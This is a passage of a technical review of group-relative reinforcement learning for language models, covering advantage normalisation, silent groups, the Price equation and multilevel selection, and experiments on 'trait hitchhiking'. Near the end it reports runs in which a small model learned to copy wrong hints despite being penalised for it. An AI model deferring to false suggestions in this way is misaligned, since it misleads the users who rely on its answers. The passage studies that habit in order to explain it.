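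Other choices in the same family are more extreme. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct responses, comes close to maximising $\log p$. This weights each prompt by $1/p$, which favours hard prompts but not easy ones. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would approximately maximise the log-odds of success.

Davis and Recht find no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$. With one prompt, they all rank policies identically. With many prompts and a model flexible enough to solve all of them, they all have the same optimum, a 100% pass rate on every prompt. Davis and Recht compare the choice to that between two standard loss functions in classification, neither of which is best for every task. But their argument depends on the model's flexibility. When improving on one prompt lowers the pass rate on another, the weights determine which prompt is favored,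 and the reweighting can then lower mean accuracy.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the GRPO update from a single group with 0-or-1 rewards. The update is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards times the difference between the average direction that favours the correct responses and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. Dr. GRPO does not divide by $\sigma$, so its multiplier is $\sigma^2$. Both multipliers are largest when the group is evenly split. When one response in eight is correct, the multiplier is 66% of its maximum in GRPO and 44% in Dr. GRPO.

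On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, they calculate that the division raises the share of total gradient weight on problems with extreme solve rates from 13.9% to 24.7%. They also ran the two algorithms on 6,000 artificial prompts, each represented only by a probability of success. GRPO raised that probability for the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

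### Silent groups and the bias of small ones

A group whose rewards are all equal, called a silent group, doesn't select for or against any trait, even if its responses differ widely in that trait. With 0-or-1 rewards, a group is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the probability that a response earns a reward of 1 and $G$ is the group size. Bay and Yearick put the share of silent groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math. The DAPO variant discards silent groups and samples others to replace them.

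The model learns only from mixed groups, so *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate the advantages are in those groups alone. It compares the estimated advantage, reward minus group mean, with the true advantage, reward minus the prompt's actual pass rate. According to its theorem, the estimate in mixed groups is too low on average when the pass rate is below one half, too high when it is above, and unbiased when it is exactly one half.

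This happens because discarding groups whose responses all get the same reward distorts the group mean. If the pass rate is 10% and the group size is eight, 43% of groups contain no correct response, and the mean reward in the mixed groups averages 17.6%. A correct response then gets an average advantage of 0.79 instead of the true 0.90, and a wrong one gets −0.17 instead of −0.10. On an easy prompt the errors are reversed, so correct responses get too much advantage and wrong ones too little penalty. The bias shrinks as groups grow.

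In the version of GRPO without the division, the expected update over all groups is $(G-1)/G$ times the true gradient, the same fraction for every prompt. In the example, the 57% of groups that are mixed produce updates about 1.5 times the true gradient on average, which makes up for the silent groups. Yang and colleagues conclude that GRPO learns too little from hard prompts, but the theorem does not establish this for this version because, as they note, the error averages zero over all groups, including silent ones.

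With the division, a correct response's normalised advantage stays below its true value whenever the pass rate is under $1/G$, as Yang and colleagues prove. At a pass rate of 5% the true value is 4.4, but no response in a group of eight can get more than $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$. This cap, also shown in the table, brings GRPO closer to the plain average of pass rates than it would be under the arcsine formula.

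Their remedy gives more weight to prompts that are hard relative to the model's recent record, and it improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. The extra weight may help for reasons unrelated to the bias, so the gains are weak evidence that the bias was harmful.

### One scale for each group or one for the batch

An algorithm can subtract the group mean but divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch. This divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it changes only the length of the step. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that batch-level scaling leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas group-level scaling applies a different factor to each prompt.

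Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, compare how batch scaling and group scaling affect a group's influence, measured by the sum of its squared advantages. Under batch scaling, this sum is proportional to the variance of the group's rewards, so groups whose rewards differ little have little influence. Under group scaling, the sum is the same for every mixed group. The choice matters little with 0-or-1 rewards and groups of eight, because the two scalings then differ by at most a factor of 1.51, up to a constant.

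Group scaling can remove differences in size between fractional rewards. Li and colleagues trained models to recommend films, books and music in reply to requests on Reddit, and one of their rewards for a title was the share of human repliers who had named it. Suppose 40 people replied to a request, and one of the model's eight responses names a title that only one of them had suggested. If the other seven responses score zero, group scaling gives that response the same advantage as if all 40 people had suggested the title.

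This is a worst case, and the measured effects were mild. For a 2-billion-parameter model trained with the fractional reward, recall (the share of the repliers' titles that appeared in the model's list of 20) was 22.5% with group scaling and 22.0% with batch scaling. With a 0-or-1 reward based on a single replier, the figures were 21.0% and 20.4%. Training with the fractional reward and group scaling did diverge on another model. The policy's measured distance from the reference policy rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps, in a run without the length controls that Li and colleagues used elsewhere.

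Group scaling also cancels prompt weights applied through the rewards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that if a developer multiplies all the 0-or-1 rewards on a prompt by a factor to make the prompt count for more, the standard deviation grows by the same factor, and the division cancels it. The factor remains if the algorithm only subtracts the mean.

### The case for normalisation and the case against

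The best theoretical argument for dividing by the standard deviation concerns step sizes. Curvature measures how quickly a gradient changes as the parameters move. A long step may overshoot where curvature is high, so a standard rule makes the step size inversely proportional to curvature. Ge and colleagues prove that, near the current parameters, the curvature of a prompt's pass rate is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. Dividing by that standard deviation therefore gives each prompt a step suited to its curvature.

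Their proof that this speeds up learning assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per prompt and a simplified policy. The main theorem also assumes that updates for different prompts do not affect one another, while a second version allows limited interaction if it is helpful. The bound for GRPO is better than the one for unnormalised training when the average standard deviation of rewards is below 3/8. For a single prompt, this means a pass rate below about 17% or above about 83%, so in theory the benefit is greatest when the prompts are either very hard or very easy for the model.

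The experimental support is partial. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reward variance and a proxy for curvature were only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.34 at the same training step and close to zero across different steps. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, training with and without the division gave similar accuracy for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, training with the division had reached about 95% on the easier problems and 85% on the harder ones, compared with 92% and 78% without it. Its lead later settled at two to three percentage points.

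This lead may come from the size of the updates rather than from curvature. As pass rates approach 100%, unnormalised advantages shrink, and dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps the updates from shrinking as much. A run without that division might catch up if it used a higher learning rate late in training.

The case against dividing by the group's standard deviation is strongest for graded rewards, where the size of a difference carries information. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained models on writing and instruction-following with rewards between 0 and 1 that combined a checklist, an overall judgement and automatic checks. They point out that responses with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 differ widely in quality, while responses with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 are nearly tied. After normalisation, both groups have advantages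 of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with only two responses, the advantages show only which one scored higher.

The grader's errors also matter most in near-ties. Weng and colleagues scored the same 16 responses to each of 100 prompts ten times and measured how often a response's advantage changed sign between scorings. The rate was 18.6% without the automatic checks and 11.8% with them, so some of what the division inflates is the grader's inconsistency. Sampling noise grows in near-ties too. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the squared error of a prompt's normalised gradient, and that bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

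Weng and colleagues dropped the division and multiplied the centred rewards by 6 instead. In a diagnostic run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the two versions started out alike, but the one without the division then improved faster and peaked higher, both in training reward and on a separate instruction-following test. They don't present this as a main result because the run used a different grader from their final experiments.

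The evidence conflicts for 0-or-1 rewards. In *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several algorithms. GRPO averaged 53.8% on six mathematics benchmarks and Dr. GRPO averaged 55.7%, the opposite order from Ge and colleagues' experiment. On hard logic puzzles, GRPO scored 17.2% and Dr. GRPO scored 26.2%.

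In the same comparison, RLOO, which subtracts the mean of the *other* responses, also scored 55.7% in mathematics but only 18.0% on the puzzles. With groups of 16, its advantages are exactly 16/15 of Dr. GRPO's, so the two should train almost the same model. Unless some other setting differed, the eight-point gap between them on the puzzles must be largely chance. These results therefore can't show whether the division helps with pass-or-fail rewards. There is better reason to leave it out when rewards are graded and the grader is noisy.

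### Regrouping responses by a trait

GRPO removes differences between prompts because it groups responses by prompt, but a developer can group them differently. Chen and colleagues split the 16 responses to each prompt into two halves by either length or entropy (how uncertain the model was about each next token). They compared each response's reward with the mean reward of either the other half or its own.

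If $m_H$ and $m_L$ are the mean rewards of the halves with high and low values of the trait, the possible advantages for a response in the high half are

$$\begin{aligned} \text{other half:}\quad & r - m_L = (r - m_H) + (m_H - m_L)\\ \text{whole group:}\quad & r - \bar r = (r - m_H) + \tfrac{1}{2}(m_H - m_L)\\ \text{own half:}\quad & r - m_H \end{aligned}$$

The ordinary centred advantage is thus the average of the other two. Comparing a response with the other half doubles the part of selection that comes from the gap between the halves, and comparing it with its own half removes that part. Neither choice builds in a preference for long or short responses, because the rewards determine the sign of the gap.

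With length as the trait, the trained models used an average of 2,176 tokens on the mathematics benchmarks when selection between the halves was off, 1,522 with the ordinary advantage and 1,008 when that selection was doubled. The model before training used 2,046. Accuracy was between 55.3% and 55.7% in all three cases. One would expect this order if shorter responses to the same prompt were more often correct and this relation drove the fall in length. On the logic puzzles, however, the lengths were 4,364, 4,896 and 3,652 tokens, which do not follow the same order.

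Grouping by entropy and comparing with the other half gave the study's best mathematics score, 57.6%. Comparing within halves did better on the puzzles, with 29.1%, but its gain over Dr. GRPO is smaller than the unexplained difference between Dr. GRPO and RLOO.

*ARC* (Tong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses grouping to keep a reward model's bias toward particular strategies out of the update. An assistant that works with tools can often answer at once, ask a clarifying question, report progress or seek confirmation, and any of these may be reasonable. If a group mixes these strategies and the reward model favors one, responses that use it get higher advantages regardless of how well they carry it out. During training, *ARC* therefore adds an instruction to each prompt that names a strategy, so that all responses in a group follow the same one. The reward model's general bias toward that strategy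 then raises the rewards of the whole group, and subtracting the group mean removes it. After training, *ARC* drops the instruction and lets the model choose. The paper reports substantial gains on tests of tool use.

The method also removes any sound information in the rewards about which strategy suits a given request, so it is worth using only if the reward model's preference between strategies is mostly bias. The same problem would arise in the hedging example if every prompt came with an instruction to hedge or not to hedge. No group would then contain both kinds of response, and the within-prompt covariance would fall from +0.016 to zero even though hedging raised the reward.

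## Multilevel selection and the Price equation applied to prompts

Evolutionary biologists have long studied reversals like the one in the hedging example. A trait can put individuals at a disadvantage inside every group and still spread through the whole population, because groups with more of the trait grow faster. In 1970 George Price published an equation that gives the exact change in a trait, and its two-level form divides that change into a part within groups and a part between them. Both forms apply to language models, with responses as the individuals and prompts as the groups, although prompts in a fixed set cannot grow at different rates the way groups of organisms can.

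### The change in a trait after one update

A policy update makes some responses more probable and others less. The ratio of a response's new probability to its old one is

$$\omega(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

so a response with $\omega = 1.1$ has become 10% more probable. Its counterpart in biology is relative fitness, the number of offspring an individual leaves divided by the population average.

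Multiplying a response's old probability by $\omega$ gives its new probability. The new trait level is therefore $\mathbb{E}[\omega(s + \Delta s)]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the old policy's responses and $\Delta s$ is the change in a response's own trait score. Subtracting the old level gives the Price equation:

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

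The last step works because $\omega$ averages one, which follows from the old and new probabilities each summing to one. Soubki and colleagues derive the equation for any model in training and apply it to GRPO. The covariance is the selection term, and $\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$ is the transmission term.

Suppose an update raises hedging from 20% to 22% on the easy prompts of the earlier example and from 80% to 82% on the hard ones.

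| Response | Share of all responses before the update | $\omega$ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, hedged | 10% | 1.100 |
| Easy prompt, plain | 40% | 0.975 |
| Hard prompt, hedged | 40% | 1.025 |
| Hard prompt, plain | 10% | 0.900 |

With $s = 1$ for a hedged response and 0 for a plain one, $\mathbb{E}[\omega s] = 0.1 \times 1.1 + 0.4 \times 1.025 = 0.52$. The selection term is $0.52 - 0.5 = 0.02$, which accounts for the whole rise in hedging from 50% to 52%.

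In biology, the transmission term accounts for differences between offspring and their parents. In training, it is zero for hedging, because hedging depends only on the text, but it can be nonzero for traits of the model's internal activity. If an update left the probability of every response unchanged but raised each response's internal score by 0.1, the selection term would be zero and the transmission term would be 0.1. Soubki and colleagues warn that such a change is hard to interpret. The network may have started to represent the same concept in a different direction, and researchers may then need to refit the scoring function after each update to keep tracking that concept.

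### Two levels of selection

Price extended his equation to groups in 1972, and the biologist William Hamilton developed the idea in 1975. The derivation applies the equation twice. The first application treats each group as a single individual, whose fitness $\Omega(x)$ and trait $S(x)$ are the averages over its members:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}_x(\Omega, S) + \mathbb{E}_x[\Omega\,\Delta S]$$

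The second application works inside each group, where it gives $\Omega\,\Delta S = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s \mid x) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s \mid x]$. Putting this into the first equation yields

$$\Delta T = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_x(\Omega, S)}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s \mid x)]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

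The between-group and within-group terms are the two terms in the law of total covariance, with $\omega$ in place of reward. They can have opposite signs, in which case the trait spreads only if the positive term is larger in magnitude.

### Bacteria that lose in every culture and gain overall

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, produced such a conflict in the laboratory with two engineered strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Producers make a small molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on an antibiotic resistance gene. Nonproducers have the gene but do not make the molecule, so they benefit from the producers' supply without the burden of making it.

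Their paper first illustrates the arithmetic with three imaginary groups of equal starting size:

| Producers at the start | Producers at the end | Growth of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 4.5-fold |
| 50% | 45% | 3-fold |
| 25% | 20% | 1.5-fold |

Producers lose five percentage points in every group, but their overall share rises from 50% to 53.3%, because the group with the most producers grows fastest. In the Price equation, the between-group term is +0.083 and the within-group term is −0.050.

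The team prepared cultures with twelve different proportions of producers, from none to all, and grew them in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Nonproducers multiplied faster within each mixture, but cultures that began with more producers grew larger, with a correlation of 0.988 over 21 trials. The team then pooled equal volumes of the ten mixed cultures and counted again. In the 19 trials with a pooled count, the producers' overall share rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

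The effect depends on groups that differ widely in composition. The team set those differences by hand in this first experiment and relied on chance in a second. They diluted a mixture so strongly that each of 288 small wells received only two or three founding cells on average, which left some wells with mostly producers and others with almost none. After growth in the antibiotic, they pooled all the wells and repeated the procedure. Over five rounds, producers went from 10% of the population to more than 95%.

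The effect also depends on timing. If the cultures grow until they run out of resources, one that began with 20% producers ends up about as large as one that began with 80%. Chuang and colleagues point out that the reversal then cannot occur.

Belonging to groups is thus not enough to make the between-group term favour cooperation. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth, 2026) simulates people who harvest a renewable resource either with restraint or as fast as possible. Selection between groups favoured restraint strongly enough to overcome selection against it among individuals when each neighbourhood had its own resource. When everyone shared one resource, selection favoured unrestrained harvesting at both levels, and the population always collapsed.

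### Why prompts cannot outgrow one another

Prompts in a fixed set resemble the cultures that have stopped growing. The average of $\omega$ over the responses to one prompt is

$$\Omega(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = 1$$

Since $\Omega$ is the same for every prompt, its covariance with the trait is exactly zero, and

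$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s \mid x)] + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Soubki and colleagues state the equation for all prompts and responses together. The split by prompt, the zero term and the comparisons with biology are this report's inferences from their definitions.

This result is stronger than the cancellation in the previous section, which applied to the *average* update under raw rewards. The between-prompt term is zero for every update, regardless of the algorithm, the reward or which samples are in the batch. If noise from between-prompt differences in reward reduces hedging in one step, the reduction appears in the equation as a negative covariance *within* prompts.

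In the hedging example, suppose prompts could multiply in proportion to their mean reward, as cultures multiply in proportion to their growth. Easy prompts have a mean reward of 0.82 and hard prompts 0.28, so easy prompts would go from half of the population to about 75%. Overall hedging would fall from 50% to 37%, even though the policy hedged two percentage points more on both kinds of prompt. With the prompts fixed, overall hedging rises to 52%.

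Differences in the trait between prompts do not change this. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (Frank, 2025) models individuals that gain by competing with their neighbours but lower the whole group's success by doing so. On a scale from 0 to 1, competitiveness evolves to $1 - r$, where $r$ is the share of the trait's total variance that lies between groups. More variance between groups gives the group's success more weight. In the hedging example, 36% of the variance lies between prompts, which would have a sizeable effect in Frank's model. But if every group has the same success, selection favours ever more competitiveness for any $r$ below one, and variance between groups slows this selection without reversing it.

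### From advantages to probability ratios

The reward affects a trait only through the changes in probability that the algorithm makes, so it does not appear in the Price equation. In the simplest idealised case, an update multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta A}$, where $A$ is its advantage and $\eta$ a small step size, and then rescales each prompt's probabilities to sum to one. To a first approximation, $\omega$ is then $1 + \eta A$, and the selection term is $\eta$ times the average product of advantage and trait. The previous section called this quantity selection on the trait.

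A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so the probability ratio on one prompt also depends on the rewards on others. Suppose hedged responses receive 0.1 more reward on easy prompts but 0.2 less on hard ones, and a single parameter controls hedging on both. With centred rewards and the same shares of hedging as before, the covariances between reward and hedging are +0.016 and −0.032, which average to −0.008. Because the average is negative, the update lowers the parameter, which reduces hedging even on the easy prompts, where hedged responses receive more reward.

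On the easy prompts, therefore, hedging covaries positively with reward but negatively with $\omega$. The Price equation uses $\omega$, so it is still exact, but a forecast based only on the easy prompts' rewards would get the direction wrong. Because the step from rewards to $\omega$ is inferred from the policy-gradient formula, the within-prompt reward covariance is only a useful first guess at what GRPO will do to a trait.

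### Soft selection and two meanings of group selection

Biologists call selection soft when individuals differ in fitness but groups do not, so groups of the same size contribute equally to the next generation. A fixed set of prompts fits this description exactly. *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Shelton and Michod, 2020) explains that whether soft selection includes any group selection depends on the method of analysis.

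The main alternative to the Price partition is contextual analysis. It fits a linear regression that predicts an individual's fitness from its own trait and the average trait of its group:

$$\omega = a + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 S(x) + \text{error}$$

Ignoring transmission, the change in the trait is then $\beta_1 \mathrm{Var}(s) + \beta_2 \mathrm{Cov}(s, S)$. The $\beta_1$ term counts as individual selection and the $\beta_2$ term as group selection.

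In the example, the regression fits perfectly, with $\beta_1 = 0.125$ and $\beta_2 = -0.125$. The variance of hedging is 0.25 and its covariance with the prompt's average is 0.09, which gives:

| Method | Individual or within-group part | Group part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price equation | +0.020 | 0 | +0.020 |
| Contextual analysis | +0.031 | −0.011 | +0.020 |

Contextual analysis finds a group effect because a response's gain in probability depends on the other responses to the same prompt. A hedged response becomes 10% more probable on an easy prompt, where most other responses are plain, but only 2.5% more probable on a hard prompt, where most are also hedged.

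The two methods agree on every observable number but define group selection differently. In the Price partition, it means that groups differ in total output, while in contextual analysis it means that a group's composition affects its members' fitness. Shelton and Michod report that the philosopher Samir Okasha found problem cases for both methods. They also report that many biologists consider soft selection a problem for contextual analysis, because the method then detects selection between groups that do not differ in fitness.

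Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, objects to both the Price partition and contextual analysis. He argues that selection at one level should be able to vary without selection at the other, and that neither method allows this because a group's output depends on its members' output. The example supports his objection to contextual analysis. When every prompt's average $\omega$ is one, $\beta_2$ always equals $-\beta_1$, so neither effect can change without the other. The Price partition is more useful for determining whether a trait rose because some prompts gained relative to others. In the example none did, so the between-group term is zero.

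### When a between-prompt term returns

The proof requires each prompt to keep its share of the data. If the share changes from $P_{\text{old}}(x)$ to $P_{\text{new}}(x)$, the average of $\omega$ on that prompt becomes $P_{\text{new}}(x)/P_{\text{old}}(x)$, and the between-prompt term is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_x(\Omega, S) = \sum_x \left[P_{\text{new}}(x) - P_{\text{old}}(x)\right] S(x)$$

A trait measured on the training batches can therefore change even if the policy does not. This formula and its applications to training are also inferences.

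One cause is a curriculum, a planned change in the training prompts. In the running example, raising the share of hard prompts from 50% to 60% adds six percentage points to the level of hedging, three times as much as the update did. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a curriculum that starts with single mathematics problems and moves on to chains of two and then three, where each problem after the first depends on the previous answer. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 36.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 28.1% after ordinary GRPO. But any trait with a higher average on chained problems, which may well include response length, would jump in the training records at each change of stage.

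Another cause is discarding groups with uniform rewards, because which groups remain depends on the policy. Xu and colleagues tracked the same model on 12,000 mathematics problems. The share of prompts with all eight responses correct rose from near zero to over 50% within 50 steps and settled around 75%, leaving roughly 3,000 prompts that the model could still learn from. Only about 5% of prompts had no correct response at step 250.

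Hard prompts make up a growing share of the surviving prompts. In the hedging example with 0-or-1 rewards and groups of eight, they account for 54% of the mixed groups. If the pass rate rose from 82% to 95% on easy prompts and from 28% to 50% on hard ones, that share would rise to 75%. Hedging in the retained batches would then rise from about 52% to about 65%, even if the policy still hedged on 20% of easy prompts and 80% of hard ones.

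Discarding groups whose rewards are all equal and sampling replacements affects the records more than the learning. These groups have advantages of zero, so replacing them makes the expected step larger without changing its direction, at least when there is no penalty for distance from a reference policy. A fixed set of held-out prompts avoids the problem with the records, because its between-prompt term is always zero.

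The term can also reappear in tasks with many turns, where it is part of what the policy learns. An assistant that uses tools sees the result of each action before it acts again, so its earlier actions help determine its later contexts. Suppose the assistant hedges in 20% of turns after a successful tool call and 80% after a failed one, and half of its calls fail. Training then reduces failures to 25% and raises hedging to 22% after successes and 82% after failures. Hedging across all turns falls from 50% to 37%, even though it rose in both contexts.

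GRPO can cause such a shift because it raises the probability of whole sequences of actions that end in high reward. The contexts those sequences pass through therefore become more common, as the cultures with many producers do. The between-group term is still zero if the analyst treats the first prompt as the group and the whole sequence of turns as one response. The policy changes in the same way under both descriptions, but what counts as selection between groups depends on how the analyst defines the groups.

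### Learning as selection among parameters

The individuals in the Price equation need not be responses. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from a population of alternative parameter settings, in which the better performers gain weight. The selection term for a parameter is its variance times the slope of performance on that parameter. With many parameters and all other influences included, the average setting changes by

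$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

The force $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of performance, and the metric $\mathbf{M}$ rescales the movement in each direction. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ covers changes that do not come from current performance, such as momentum from earlier steps, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is noise.

In natural selection, $\mathbf{M}$ is the matrix of trait variances and covariances. In Newton's method, it is the inverse of the curvature. Stochastic gradient descent uses the force with sampling noise, and the optimiser Adam adds momentum and its own rescaling. A neural network usually has one parameter setting rather than a population, which Frank treats as the limit where the population shrinks to a point and the slopes become gradients. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Ge and colleagues justified by curvature, would belong to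 the metric, but this too is an inference because Frank does not discuss GRPO.

Frank also describes learning algorithms with real selection between groups. In some of them, several agents train separately by gradient descent, and a copy of a strong agent periodically replaces a weak one. If a developer trained one copy of a model on easy prompts and another on hard ones, then kept whichever earned more reward on its own prompts, the copy trained on easy prompts would probably be kept, and its habits would carry over to the hard prompts. Ordinary GRPO has no such selection between groups because it trains one set of parameters on all the prompts.

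### Can an identity explain anything?

The Price equation is true by definition, and it cannot predict the new policy because computing $\omega$ requires both the old and new policies. Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, describes this as perhaps the main criticism of such general models in biology. The usual reply is that they show which quantities matter, and that researchers can add assumptions to get more specific models with testable predictions.

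Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, compare two descriptions of a population divided into groups. One gives each individual a fitness that depends on its type and its group, and the other gives each group a total output and each type a share of that output. Simple formulas translate one description into the other, and both predict the next generation from the present groups. Predicting later generations with either description also requires a rule for how new groups form.

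For a fixed set of prompts, the rule for forming groups is trivial, but a forecast still needs a rule for the next $\omega$. Soubki and colleagues present the Price equation as accounting for changes that have already happened, and say that forecasting would need a closure, an added assumption that links the quantities at one step to those at the next. One candidate is to set $\omega = 1 + \eta A$, but this may fail, most obviously because of shared parameters.

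The Price equation can rule out explanations even though it is an identity. Suppose a model hedges less after training, measured on the same held-out prompts as before. If hedging is treated as a trait of the text, the drop must come from changes in probability among responses to the same prompts. It cannot come from easy prompts, where the model seldom hedges, gaining weight over hard ones, because the between-prompt term is zero.

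### When the partition misleads about causes

A term in the partition need not correspond to a cause. Shelton and Michod give the example of deer herds. If speed helps each deer survive, herds with faster members will do better, and the Price equation's term for selection between herds will be nonzero even if belonging to a herd has no effect on survival. Lehtonen notes that the same happens if a researcher divides an unstructured population into arbitrary groups. The equation splits the change correctly for any grouping, so a biologist needs separate evidence that the groups matter.

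This problem does not arise when the groups are prompts. Because $\omega$ averages one on every prompt, it also averages one over any collection of whole prompts, such as all medical questions or all questions from one source. No such grouping, however arbitrary, can produce a false between-group term while the prompt mix is fixed. A grouping that splits responses to the same prompt, such as one that separates long responses from short ones, can produce a false term because its groups can gain or lose probability.

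The within-prompt term need not be causal either, as the experiments on reasoning length suggested. Biologists distinguish selection *for* a trait that affects fitness from selection *of* a trait that only accompanies one that does. Soubki and colleagues give the example of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959. Within a few generations many also had floppy ears and curled tails, so there was selection of these traits even though Belyaev selected only for tameness.

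Hedging could rise in the same way, because careful responses hedge more and are correct more often. To test this, a developer could remove the hedges from a sample of responses, leave the rest of the text alone and grade both versions. If the rewards do not change, hedging must be rising because of something that accompanies it.

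## Experiments that track traits the reward does not mention

Soubki and colleagues began with a simulation in which they could compute everything exactly. They then applied the Price equation to two language models, a small one that received hints and a larger one whose internal features they tracked. For these models they had to estimate the covariance, because there are far more possible responses than anyone could list. The reward depended only on the quality or correctness of a response. They call it "trait hitchhiking" when training shifts probability between responses and so raises or lowers a trait that the reward does not target.

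They define a trait as hitchhiking whenever its average selection term differs from zero. Almost every trait will meet this condition, so the direction and size of the change matter more than whether the trait counts as hitchhiking.

To estimate the selection term, they sampled responses from the model before an update, computed the probability ratio $\omega$ for each one, and took its covariance with the trait scores. As a check, they drew separate responses from the models before and after the update and compared the average trait levels directly. Because the Price equation is true by definition, a match shows only that the sampling was accurate. The equation does not determine which traits moved or in which direction, so those are the empirical findings.

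### A simulation with 512 prompts

The simulated policy was a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Each of the 8,192 prompt-action pairs had a hidden quality drawn from a normal distribution, and higher quality made a reward of 1 more likely. Each pair also had or lacked a trait, which depended partly on the hidden quality and partly on random noise. A parameter $\gamma$ between −1 and 1 set the strength and sign of the link between quality and trait. The trait did not affect the reward.

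All actions began with equal probability. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when $\gamma$ was positive and less common when $\gamma$ was negative, although the rewards were the same in every case. The cumulative selection term matched the trait's path to numerical precision.

The simulation cannot show whether training follows the correlation within prompts or the one across all prompts. Quality varied independently from pair to pair, so about fifteen sixteenths of the covariance between reward and trait lay within prompts, and the rest, which lay between prompts, had the same sign on average. Each prompt also had its own entries in the table, so an update for one prompt had no effect on the others. Both points are inferences from the design. A real model shares its parameters across prompts, and the experiments with hints suggest that this sharing matters.

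### Training with hints that are sometimes wrong

Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four options. In some runs, the prompts had no hints. In the others, each prompt included a hint, such as "My guess is B," that was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with groups of eight.

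To measure how much a wrong hint influenced the model, they asked it a fixed set of 512 questions in two versions, each suggesting a different wrong option. They calculated how much more often the model chose the option suggested in the first version when it saw that version than when it saw the second. The difference is 0 if the hint has no effect, as with a model that guesses or always picks B, and 1 if the model always copies the hint.

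| Correct hints in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The model could do the arithmetic easily, since the models trained without hints answered 99% of the questions correctly when no hint appeared. In every condition, the final estimate from the Price equation, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.016 of the measured change.

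Three runs per condition are too few to establish how the risk grows with hint accuracy. But all five affected runs were among the nine in which hints were correct at least half the time. If the hints had made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1.5%.

### How a penalised habit could spread

A response that follows a wrong hint always earns a reward of 0, so its advantage is negative, or zero if the whole group failed. Yet in five runs, the model came to follow wrong hints almost every time.

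The analysis by Shapira and colleagues would predict the opposite. It assumes an idealised policy that can adjust its responses to each prompt independently, so agreement with a false belief increases on a prompt only if agreeing responses tend to earn more reward there. A correctness reward gives those responses less, so agreement should fall. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a correctness reward that favoured agreement would point to a faulty checker, but the checker in the hint experiment worked as intended.

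The likeliest explanation is that the model learned one rule, "copy the hint", across all prompts. Soubki and colleagues do not test this, and the following argument is an inference from their design. Suppose the model starts by guessing, so it picks each option a quarter of the time. On a prompt with a correct hint, the covariance between following it and reward is $0.25 \times 0.75 = +0.1875$. On a prompt with a wrong hint it is $-0.25 \times 0.25 = -0.0625$. If a share $q$ of the hints is correct, the average within-prompt covariance is

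$$0.1875\,q - 0.0625\,(1-q) = 0.25\,q - 0.0625$$

The average within-prompt covariance is negative when hints are correct 10% of the time, zero at 25% and positive at 50% and above, so it correctly predicts the conditions in which the model learned the habit. Dividing by the standard deviation does not move the zero point from 25%, because a guessing model has the same pass rate on both kinds of prompt. The covariance on wrong-hint prompts alone gives the wrong prediction.

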